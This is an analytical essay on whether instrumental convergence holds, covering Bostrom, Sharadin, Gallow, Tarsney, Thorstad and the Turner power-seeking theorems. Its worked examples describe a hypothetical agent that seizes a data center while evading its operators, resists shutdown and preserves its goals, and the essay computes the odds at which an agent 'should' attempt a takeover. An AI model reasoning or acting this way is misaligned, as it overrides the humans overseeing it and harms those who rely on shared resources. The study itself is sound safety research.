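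Sharadin thinks this improvement ruins the case for dangerous convergence. Suppose someone tells you that, almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people, because he is more likely to achieve his goals if he eats people than if he eats poison. This is probably true, but it shouldn't make you afraid of Brett unless you expect him to have to choose between the two.

The premise about resources also depends on which options are being compared. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, because it would do better that way. But Sharadin says that this reason would be dangerous only if the agent had to choose between those two options, and that we could prevent this by giving every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be much more dangerous, but he denies that most agents would have one. If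 he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars won't make him any more likely to succeed than one dollar will, and if someone wants to be middle class, a huge fortune would defeat that goal.

Sharadin therefore thinks that none of the true comparisons are dangerous. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet, but Bostrom's discussion suggests one.

### How many goals are left?

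Bostrom argued that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had counted correctly. Extra money could similarly help someone who wants a stick of gum. Suppose that someone with a dollar has a 0.999 probability of getting the gum by tonight, since the store might be closed or the price might have gone up. Suppose also that someone with a million dollars has a 0.9999 probability, because he could pay a driver to try every store in town. On the contrastive account, any increase in probability counts as promotion, however small. So having a million dollars rather than one could promote a great many modest goals, although not the goal of being middle class.

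But someone who tries to make a million dollars before buying his gum is unlikely to have any gum by tonight. Sharadin applies this distinction between having resources and pursuing them to open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He allows that the pi agent might do better if it *had* extreme resources. But pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways. In the example above, the pi agent's probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.6 if it seizes the data center instead of renting a computer.

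This reply depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose the pi agent becomes so good at avoiding its operators that the probability of getting caught falls from 0.4 to 0.01. It now has a 0.99 probability of success if it seizes the data center and still 0.9 if it rents. Seizing rather than renting therefore promotes its goal, and the people who rely on the data center have reason to worry. A basic income wouldn't protect them, because the agent already has the option of renting. Bostrom's strongest claims about resources were about very capable agents like this one.

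So a comparison can be both true and dangerous if the agent is powerful enough and has a suitable goal. Sharadin nearly concedes this when he says that an agent with an open-ended goal would be scary if acquiring extreme resources promoted that goal. He also replies that Bostrom needs to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, not just that they could.

How damaging this is depends on what Bostrom means by "a wide range of final goals". A powerful agent could use enormous resources to compute pi, make paperclips, cure diseases or explore the galaxy. These goals are very different, so they seem to make up a wide range, even if they leave out most possible goals. Sharadin's examples count against the stronger claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal needs something close to that claim to predict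 what the agent will do.

### Fit between a goal and the world

A fit-based account starts from the idea that people try to make the world match their goals. On this account, an action promotes a goal if the world in which the agent performs it fits the goal better than the world did before. If someone wants to count all the sand on a beach, the world fits her goal better when she has counted 99 percent of the grains than when she has counted half, and she promotes her goal with every grain she counts.

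Sharadin argues that this account doesn't support the premise about resources either. Unless a goal is itself about resources, he says, having more of them doesn't make the world match the goal any better. If he has a million dollars and wants a stick of gum, another dollar doesn't bring the world any closer to one in which he has the gum. Similarly, if the pi agent has calculated 4 trillion digits and then gets a second computer, it still has 4 trillion digits.

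But this argument considers only the moment just after the agent gets the computer. By December, the agent might have calculated 6 trillion more digits than it would have without the computer. If we compare whole futures, the one with the computer fits the agent's goal better. Sharadin's earlier paper described fit as a match between a desire and the "causal upshot" of an action, and the extra digits are surely part of the upshot of getting the computer.

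The fit-based account has trouble with ordinary means if we consider only the next moment. Buying a magnifying glass wouldn't promote the goal of counting sand, because the buyer hasn't counted any grains yet. A theory that gives her no instrumental reason to buy one doesn't help us much in deciding whether an AI would have an instrumental reason to get computers. Sharadin recognizes that fit alone isn't enough here, and notes that defenders of the account usually combine it with probability. He thinks this brings back the need for contrasts, and with it his earlier objection.

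It is not obvious how to combine fit and probability. Increasing either one may not be enough to promote a goal. Suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49, and someone offers to trade her 49 bars for a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 100 bars. She has no other way to get more chocolate, so the trade would raise her probability of getting all 100 from 0 to 0.01. It would still be a terrible trade, and Sharadin and Dellsén think it clearly wouldn't promote her desire.

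They solve this by using *expected fit*, which is the average fit of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EF(φ, D) = Σ pr(*o* | φ) × F(*o*, D)

Here D is the agent's desire, and F(*o*, D) measures how well an outcome *o* fits it, from 0 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes the desire if φ has the higher expected fit. If we measure fit by the share of the 100 bars that Annie gets, the expected fit is 0.49 if she keeps her chocolate and 0.01 if she trades it.

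To apply this to the pi agent, suppose that its goal is to calculate the first 10 trillion digits this year, and that fit is the proportion it completes. If it carries on or rents a computer and falls short, it will still have 8 trillion digits. If it tries to seize the data center and its operators catch it, it will have only 1 trillion. The expected fit of each option is then:

- Carry on: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86
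- Rent a computer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98
- Seize the data center: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

On the purely probabilistic account, seizing the data center rather than carrying on promotes the agent's goal, because it raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6. On the expected-fit account it doesn't, because it lowers expected fit from 0.86 to 0.64. The accounts disagree because only expected fit counts the digits the agent calculates when it falls short. An agent that cared about those digits would carry on, while one that cared only about reaching all 10 trillion would seize the data center. If renting a computer were also an option, both agents would do that instead.

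Expected fit doesn't rule out dangerous behavior either. If the probability of getting caught falls to 0.01, the expected fit of seizing the data center rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991, slightly higher than the 0.98 for renting.

### Can expected utility do the job?

Decision theorists can rank an agent's options by expected utility without deciding which of them promote its goal. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, an option's expected utility is the probability that it will succeed. If utility measures how well an outcome fits the agent's goal, expected utility is expected fit. In effect, the contrastive accounts compare the agent's options two at a time.

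Expected utility also works better for an agent that wants as many digits as possible. No outcome fully satisfies this goal, so it's unclear what the probability of achieving it is, or which outcome should have a fit of 1. We can avoid this problem by using the number of digits as the utility, as in the earlier example of breaking into a neighboring system.

Defenders of convergence could therefore drop the word "promotes". Gallow, a critic of the convergence thesis, says that his assumptions about instrumental rationality are "just standard expected utility theory." If expected utility is enough to predict what an agent will do, Sharadin is wrong to say that arguments like Bostrom's require an account of promotion. Those arguments would need one only if they were about what agents have an instrumental reason to do.

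But using expected utility doesn't make the defenders' task any easier. They would have to show that acquiring extreme resources is the *best* option for a wide range of goals, which is harder than showing that there is some reason to do it. Arbital's example of the overpriced plane ticket illustrates this point. Sharadin's emphasis on alternatives is just as important in decision theory as in the theory of reasons.

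We also need to know which probabilities to use. Sharadin and Dellsén think their account can be read equally well in two ways. We can use objective chances to work out which actions in fact promote a desire, or an agent's own credences to work out which actions promote it in that agent's opinion. Suppose the pi agent's operators are watching it closely, but it is almost sure that they aren't. Seizing the data center might then promote its goal according to its own credences, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. To predict what the agent will do, we should use its credences, since it can only act on those.

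### Some reason and most reason

The premise about resources would be easy to defend if the standard for promoting a goal were low enough. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019), proposes that we promote an outcome when we make it more likely than it would have been if we had done "something (anything) else." Sharadin suggests in a note that this view also undermines Bostrom's argument, because acquiring extreme resources will rarely beat all of an agent's other options. But Elson says that his account "makes promotion easy and reasons cheap", which suggests that an action has to beat only one alternative.

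On that reading, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources, since it could nearly always do something worse. The pi agent, for example, could delete itself. But the agent would also have a reason to smash half its processors, because this would be better than smashing all of them. Nobody would predict that it will do this, so knowing only that an agent has a reason to do something helps very little in predicting what it will do.

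Sharadin follows other writers in asking only whether agents would have these dangerous reasons, not how strong the reasons would be. He suspects they would usually be extremely weak. He adds that even if agents always had a reason to acquire extreme resources, we shouldn't expect them to do so regularly if they usually had a stronger reason to do something else.

Whether a weak reason makes an agent safer depends on what else the agent wants. Suppose the pi agent has a 0.99 probability of success if it seizes the data center and a 0.9 probability if it rents a computer. If its desire to reach the digit has a strength of 100, its reason to seize the data center rather than rent has a strength of 100 × (0.99 − 0.9) = 9. If it also has a desire of strength 20 not to disrupt the lives of the data center's users, it will rent a computer, because 20 is greater than 9. But if it wants only to reach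 the digit, and both options are equally available, it has no opposing reason and will seize the data center. It would do the same if the difference in probability were one in a million.

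## Do expected-utility models show that most goals lead to the same subgoals?

Expected-utility models show that, in certain kinds of decisions, agents with randomly chosen goals would keep their options open more often than they would give them up. The models provide much less support for the claim that most agents would seize resources, and on their own they provide little evidence about the goals real machines will have.

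Expected-utility models go further than means-end coherence because they rank everything an agent could do, taking drawbacks and risks into account. In the earlier break-in example, we can use them to decide whether the pi agent should try to get a computer it could manage without. The models also give "most goals" a precise meaning. If each possible goal corresponds to a utility function, we can ask what share of utility functions make a given action best.

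Expected-utility models assume that an agent can compare any two options, that its preferences don't run in a circle like those of Omohundro's traveler, and that it weighs outcomes consistently by its credences. They don't need a theory of where reasons come from. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats expected utility as an assumption about what it is to be instrumentally rational. The assumption doesn't restrict an agent's final goals, because an agent could rank outcomes in any way and still maximize expected utility. Tarsney admits that the assumption is substantive, and he is skeptical of arguments like Omohundro's that agents must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation.

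### Swapping the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known results of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate determines how much the agent cares about later rewards.

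Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, in which case it stays off forever, or stay on. If it stays on, it then chooses between calculating pi forever and making paperclips forever. The agent is very patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. Now take any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them to the three final states:

| Off | Pi | Paperclips | Best first move |
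|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and the same would be true if the rewards were 100, 7 and −5. This is roughly what Turner and his co-authors mean by "most" reward functions. They start with one reward function, swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make each action the better one. An action tends to be optimal if it is better under at least as many of these functions as the alternative is, whichever reward function they start with.

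The proof pairs each reward function that favors shutdown with one that favors staying on. If a reward function makes shutdown better than staying on, swapping the rewards for being off and calculating pi produces a function that makes staying on better. In general, this guarantees only that the reward functions favoring shutdown don't outnumber those favoring staying on. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the guarantee in a toy environment where shutdown is one of four states in which the agent can remain forever. There, at least three-quarters of reward functions favor staying on. The paper also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

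The agent's patience matters, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would give no weight to the options that staying on opens up later. It would compare being off with being on and not yet doing anything, and it would be as likely to prefer one as the other.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, which is roughly how well an agent could do from there on average, across many reward functions:

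POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate, R(*s*) is the reward for the current state *s*, and V\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting optimally from *s* onward. E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the current state's reward, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state in our example has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The on state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

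Agents don't always seek power in this sense, though it might seem trivial that they would. In an example from the paper's appendix, one move takes the agent to a place from which it can reach three final states, and another takes it to a place from which it can reach only two of those three. The first place has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if the rewards are random, the second move has a two-thirds chance of being optimal, because going through the more powerful place would usually be a detour.

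Keeping options open can also be harmless. The same theorems suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it right away, because the robot can't put it back together and smashing it would leave fewer states to choose from.

The paper's theorems cover optimal behavior in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while trained systems rarely behave optimally and usually can't observe everything. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it leaves open when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

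### Desires drawn at random

Gallow draws an agent's desires at random instead of permuting them. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, has a number for how much she likes it. We expect the same number for every world, and think the actual number is as likely to be above this by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much she likes one world doesn't change our probabilities for how much she likes another.

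Gallow's Proposition 1 is that, if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor the first and infinitely many favor the second. For example, Sia might want only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and then she would be wrong to stop and develop advanced technology. Gallow doesn't think this threatens the convergence thesis, which is about what agents are likely to do. Infinitely many desires can favor an action even if most don't, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million even though most aren't.

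Gallow's later Proposition 3 does concern likelihood. If Sia's desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. If she can only seize a power grid or leave it alone, there is a 50 percent chance that she will prefer to seize it. But when she has three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the one she most prefers, and Gallow finds three such biases.

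One bias is toward actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two of Sia's options have certain outcomes, and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. Her expected utility for the coin toss is the average of two random numbers, so it will usually be less extreme than a single random number. It is therefore less likely to be the highest or the lowest of the three. If the numbers all come from the same bell curve, the coin toss will be best about 30 percent of the time and each certain option about 35 percent. Gallow doubts that this bias favors the items on Bostrom's list. For example, if Sia makes herself more intelligent, she may find it harder to predict what she will do next.

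Sia is also biased toward preserving her desires. Suppose that she will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, and that tonight she can change her desires so that she will choose *a*. Changing them guarantees *a*, while keeping them gets her whichever of the two she now prefers. Even if she cares about the change itself, she is comparing one random utility with the higher of two others. If all three come from the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep her desires. This assumes that she judges tomorrow's choice by today's desires, which is the assumption at issue in the timing problem.

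Finally, Sia favors actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of five days, and the offers end once she takes one. The chance that she likes the first prize best is one in five, so there is an 80 percent chance that she will wait. The same effect appears in the shutdown table, because the best of several random numbers is usually higher than one random number.

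Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. He finds no general bias toward self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He gives an example in which the option that can lead to more choices also makes survival less likely. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so a Sia who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

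This seems to conflict with the result about shutdown because the two models represent shutdown differently. The model with permuted rewards treats being off as a single state with a single reward, whereas in Gallow's model history continues after Sia is off, and she may care a great deal about what happens then. He agrees that she would tend to stay on if that were the only way to have more choices, but he denies that survival and choice always go together.

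He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either. Similarly, a random agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate humanity.

### An upgrade that every agent wants

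Some readers of Gallow's draft objected that a model of one-off choices leaves out the point of instrumental goals, which is to put yourself in a better position later. Gallow replied that he started with easy cases and then extended his results to sequences of choices. If Sia chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, her choice among plans is just like a one-off choice among actions. So she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

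The readers answered that comparing two particular plans doesn't show how most of the best plans begin. In a simple example, an agent controls a dial that starts at 0. It has three turns, each of which moves the dial one notch up or down. It can instead use its first turn to upgrade its equipment, so that each later turn moves the dial three notches. Half of all possible agents want the dial as high as possible, and the other half want it as low as possible.

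The plan "up, up, up" leaves the dial at 3, while "upgrade, up, up" leaves it at 6. Half the agents prefer the first plan and half prefer the second, as Gallow says. Yet every agent's best plan begins with the upgrade, because agents that want a high number can then reach 6 and those that want a low number can then reach −6. Gallow's 50 percent result is therefore compatible with every agent pursuing the same subgoal.

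Gallow could point out that this example breaks his rule that we can't infer how much an agent likes one outcome from how much it likes another. If the agent prefers 3 to 1, we can infer that it likes 6 even more. Suppose instead that how much it likes each final position is random and independent of the others. It can reach −3, −1, 1 and 3 without the upgrade, and only −6, 0 and 6 with it. It would then need the upgrade to reach its favorite of the seven positions only three times in seven.

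Whether better equipment is a convergent subgoal therefore depends partly on whether agents value similar outcomes similarly. Some readers criticized Gallow's independence condition for ruling out this similarity, and they seem right about most goals anyone would give a machine. An agent that likes a world with 10 trillion digits of pi will probably like a world with one more digit about as much. But the dial example also assumes that every agent wants an extreme. An agent that wanted the dial at exactly 1 would have no use for the upgrade.

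The readers' own example was much more complex, with a million steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. It seemed clear to them that most random agents would acquire technology and resources early and use them later. Gallow said he wasn't confident about what would happen. He said Sia would have some bias toward those plans because there are more of them, but also some against them because they leave more to chance.

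### Four kinds of power

Tarsney tries to rescue what is true in the convergence thesis with fewer assumptions. His agents face decision trees, which branch at choices and at chance events and end in one of at least three outcomes. A utility function is random, in his sense, if it comes from a distribution with these properties:

- Swapping the utilities of different outcomes makes no difference to how probable the utility function is.
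- The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions in advance.
- The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent, but the swapping condition still rules out any general tendency to value neighboring dial positions alike.

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Let L(*t*) be the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from a situation *t* by choosing different strategies. Roughly, an agent has more power when this set is larger. Tarsney makes "larger" precise in four ways and asks how likely a random agent is to choose the situation that gives it more power. The preference for power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that situation as the alternative, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability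 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution of agents that meets his conditions.

| Kind of power | *t*₁ gives more power than *t*₂ if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | L(*t*₁) contains all of L(*t*₂) and more | Strict |
| Interiority | L(*t*₂) lies inside L(*t*₁), away from its edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
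| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion means the agent can do everything it could do before and something else. This can't hurt, but it might not help if the agent doesn't want the extra lotteries. Interiority means the agent can improve its odds of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Suppose there are three outcomes, each with a probability of 1/3 if the agent does nothing. If a computer would let the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and lower the others to 1/4 each, every agent that isn't indifferent between all three will want the computer.

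Relabeling lets us compare situations that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens convergence. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of the first outcome, a 1/3 chance of the second and a 1/6 chance of the third. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of the first two outcomes, and the other raises the chance of the second to 2/3 and lowers the first to 1/6. By the permuted inclusion criterion, going down gives the agent more power. But any agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and a random agent is as likely to have that preference as the opposite one.

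These results give some support to items on Bostrom's list that Gallow doesn't derive. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If the agent could get that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as destruction, and usually more. Free information also never reduces the set of available lotteries, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computers might even satisfy interiority if they would help with any goal, although Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous.

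The disagreement with Gallow is partly about how finely to describe outcomes. Gallow thinks a real agent might care about what it does along the way as well as how things end. For instance, the pi agent might not want to interrupt its calculations to collect resources. If an agent cares whether it was destroyed or merely did nothing, those are different outcomes, so doing nothing won't give it the same lottery as being destroyed. Tarsney acknowledges that his argument about survival requires some idealization.

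He also acknowledges that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs, so inclusion and interiority will rarely apply exactly. He proves that no ranking of *all* situations can predict what random agents will tend to choose, so a better definition of power could not solve the problem. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other nine with a probability of 1/9. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

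An "easy to please" agent might give nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one outcome a utility of 0. It prefers the first ability, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. A "hard to please" agent might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers the second ability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which ability a random agent will probably want unless we know which kind is more common.

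The results are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing else would serve an expected-utility maximizer better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so we can see why an agent would be tempted to seek it without exactly ranking lesser kinds of power.

How much risk an agent would take for such power depends on what it can expect without it. Suppose an agent would get a utility of 0.99 from a successful takeover and 0 from a failed one. If it expects a utility of 0.4 from leaving humans in charge, it should attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above about 40 percent. If it expects 0.95, it should attempt one only when its chance is above about 96 percent. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence about AI agents in a world like ours, where nobody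 can hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to get it has large downsides.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

The argument for catastrophe requires that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the theorems of Turner and his co-authors don't establish it. Even if many agents would pursue power, most might settle for a modest amount.

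He first objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as trying to take over. The pi agent, for instance, might avoid shutdown just by copying itself to a rented server. If a machine were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop it, but not why it was trying to disempower them. And if power is the ability to achieve one's goals, an agent could seek it to save whales.

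Thorstad next objects that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose developers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large group of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. In the earlier shutdown example, if ten different dreams replaced the off state, staying on would be best in only 2 of 12 cases.

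One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one dream and another, or between dreaming and being off, whereas pi and paperclips are different. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but thinks it undermines the original argument. If ten similar dreams shouldn't count as ten options, we can't count an agent's options until we know which differences it would care about, and permuting the rewards was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

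His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most ways of rearranging those values among the states would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values reversed. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three-quarters of the possible rearrangements of his values across the four options would make a crime his favorite, but adding those options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

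This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's behavior by counting permutations. Turner and his co-authors partly anticipate it. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't prove.

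Tarsney's result about nearly absolute power bears more directly on the question of degree. It implies that an agent with a good enough chance of taking over might try, even if it started with only modest influence. But the agent might not have to take power from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost any. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

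### Are real goals anything like random ones?

None of these models predicts which goals engineers will give to machines. Sampling goals at random represents our ignorance, but we are not completely ignorant about a machine that someone has trained for a purpose. Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals will be close to random, and says that these agents may turn out to have values that make them predictably uninterested in power. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument.

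When training goes wrong, the resulting goal is often close to the intended one. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where there were many of them, and then caused deforestation in new environments. We would not expect mistakes like these if someone had shuffled the rewards at random, since that could just as easily have produced an agent that valued something unrelated to the task, such as standing in a corner.

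Thorstad expects such mistakes to shrink as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This shows that a model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do while working on a difficult task.

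Real goals could also be more dangerous than random ones. In the shutdown table, being off is as likely to get the highest reward as calculating pi. But few developers would give the highest reward to being off, because they want machines that finish tasks, and a machine usually has to be running to do that. So a machine with a useful job may be much more likely than an agent with random goals to have a reason to stay on.

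Developers also want machines that obey their operators and don't harm anyone, and a random draw of goals would hardly ever produce that combination. An average over all possible goals could therefore overstate or understate the chance that a real system would seek power. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but we can't infer from an average over random goals whether the real chance is anywhere near that. Gallow concludes that we need to study which goals AI systems are likely to have. For a particular system, it would help to know whether its goal always rewards having more, how much weight it gives to not harming people, and what it can expect if it leaves them in charge.

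## What should an agent do when it is certain that its goal cannot be attained?

An agent that cares about only one goal, and is certain that the goal is unattainable, has no instrumental reason to seek computers, power or its own survival. But expected utility theory permits the agent to do anything, including seek these things.

Suppose an agent wants only to write down the last digit of pi. Its goal is all or nothing, so a trillion correct digits are worth no more to it than none. It knows that the digits never end, so its credence that it will succeed is 0 whatever it does. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the expected utility of each action equals the agent's credence that the action would lead to success, which is 0. Giving success a utility of a billion would make no difference, because a billion times 0 is still 0.

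A subgoal's value to the agent is the best it can expect with the subgoal minus the best it can expect without it. Acquiring a second computer, staying switched on and finding a better algorithm each have a value of 0 − 0 = 0. If programmers plan to make the agent want paperclips instead, it has no reason to stop them, since it will fail by its present standard either way. It has no reason to welcome the change either, because paperclips, though attainable, are worth nothing to it now.

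The agent doesn't even have a reason to check whether it has made a mistake. Under Bayes's rule, an agent updates on evidence by multiplying its old credence by a number that depends on the evidence, so a credence of exactly 0 stays at 0. An agent that gave itself one chance in a trillion could have a reason to check, because evidence could raise its credence.

The argument holds whenever *p* is the same for every action, even if *p* isn't zero. A football fan watching at home may think her team has a 0.4 chance of winning. If nothing she does can affect the match, each of her actions has an expected utility of 0.4 with respect to that goal, so the goal gives her no reason to shout at the television. The same is true of an agent that is certain to succeed whatever it does.

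An agent that cares only about the last digit loses nothing it values by pursuing a subgoal. Using electricity, for example, would matter only if the agent could otherwise use it for something it wanted. But suppose the agent also slightly dislikes using electricity, and assigns each kilowatt-hour a utility of −1. A second computer that uses 500 kilowatt-hours then has a utility of −500. Anything the agent dislikes about pursuing a subgoal counts against that subgoal, and the last digit provides no utility to offset it.

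### A second goal decides everything

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 million to finding the last digit, and *S* is the utility it gets from everything else. If the agent is certain that it cannot find the digit, the expected utility of an action is 0 × 1,000,000 plus the expected value of *S*, which is just the expected value of *S*. If its only other goal is to avoid using electricity, that goal now determines everything it does.

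The table compares three agents. The first cares only about the last digit of pi. The second also dislikes using electricity. The third also wants as many digits as possible, with each trillion digits worth 1, and is skilled enough to expect a large gain from seizing a data center.

| Action | Last digit only | Also dislikes using electricity | Also wants more digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
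| Carry on as it is | 0 | −5 | 8 |
| Seize a data center | 0 | −100 | 40 |

The second agent will accept shutdown, while the third will seize the data center. Both care far more about the last digit than about anything else, but that goal does not affect what either of them does. The second goal does not have to be strong either. If we divided every number in the last column by a million, the third agent would make the same choice.

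Giving a powerful machine an impossible goal would make it harmless only if the machine cared about nothing else, or if its other preferences were harmless on their own. Otherwise the usual argument for instrumental convergence would apply to those preferences, with no competition from the main goal.

### What an indifferent agent does

Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose an option if no other option has higher expected utility. When all options tie, the agent may choose any of them, including seizing the data center. Doing nothing is also one of the options, so the theory permits it but doesn't require it.

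The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a tie with a shopper who ought to take a can of beans and has two equally good cans to choose from. She may take the left one, but it isn't true that she ought to. She still has a reason to take one of the cans. The agent that wants the last digit doesn't have even that much reason to act, but it will still do something if it is running.

What the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose it picks at random, and taking over a data center requires 20 steps in the right order, with 10 options at each step. Its chance of taking all 20 is one in 10²⁰. An agent that wanted the computers would take each step to get closer to them, but this agent has no reason to continue, even after 19 steps. Picking at random therefore makes the agent very unlikely to complete a long and difficult plan, but it can still easily take a short harmful action.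 If one of its 10 options is to delete a hospital's records, it has a 10 percent chance of doing so each time it chooses.

Other ways of breaking ties are less random. Many programs that search for the best option return the first one they find when several are equally good, so the agent's behavior could depend on the order of a list. Or the agent might continue with whatever it was doing. If it had spent a year taking over computers before it learned that pi has no last digit, it would then go on taking them over, even though it expected to gain nothing from them. This is consistent with expected utility theory, because stopping wouldn't be any better by the agent's standard.

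So the theory allows an agent with an unattainable goal to acquire resources, but it no longer explains why agents with different goals would tend to do so. The explanation would have to come from how engineers built the agents to break ties.

### No action promotes the goal

Accounts of promotion lead to a similar result more directly. For the last digit, the probability of success is 0 whether the agent acts, does nothing, or does something else, and it is also 0 just before the agent acts. No action raises the probability above any of these baselines, so on a probabilistic account no action promotes the goal, and none promotes it more than another.

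Sharadin assumes that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only when doing it would promote one of its goals. On this assumption, an agent whose only goal is unattainable has no instrumental reasons at all. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it, and suggests that every agent would have an instrumental reason to press it, whatever its goals. He adds that technical complications may keep this from being strictly true. An agent that wants only to find the last digit of pi seems to be an exception, since pi has no last digit and no button could achieve that goal.

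Sharadin points out that Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals and circumstances, so one possible goal that gives an agent no reason to be dangerous doesn't refute it. Finding the last digit of pi is a strange goal, and few engineers would give it to a machine.

But ordinary goals can become unattainable too. A machine whose goal is to deliver a package by noon might still have the package at 12:01. A chess program might reach a position from which it can't win. If these machines have no other goals, they are then in the same position as the agent that wants the last digit. The convergence argument may describe their behavior well while their goals are attainable but not afterward.

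### Hume and Kant on hopeless ends

In the introduction to *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume remarks that a desire vanishes as soon as we learn that we can't satisfy it. He presents this as a fact about psychology, to explain how people can be content once they have reached the limits of what human reason can discover. Even as psychology, the remark is too strong, since people often go on wanting a dead friend to be alive. And a machine might keep a hopeless goal indefinitely if nobody designed it to do otherwise.

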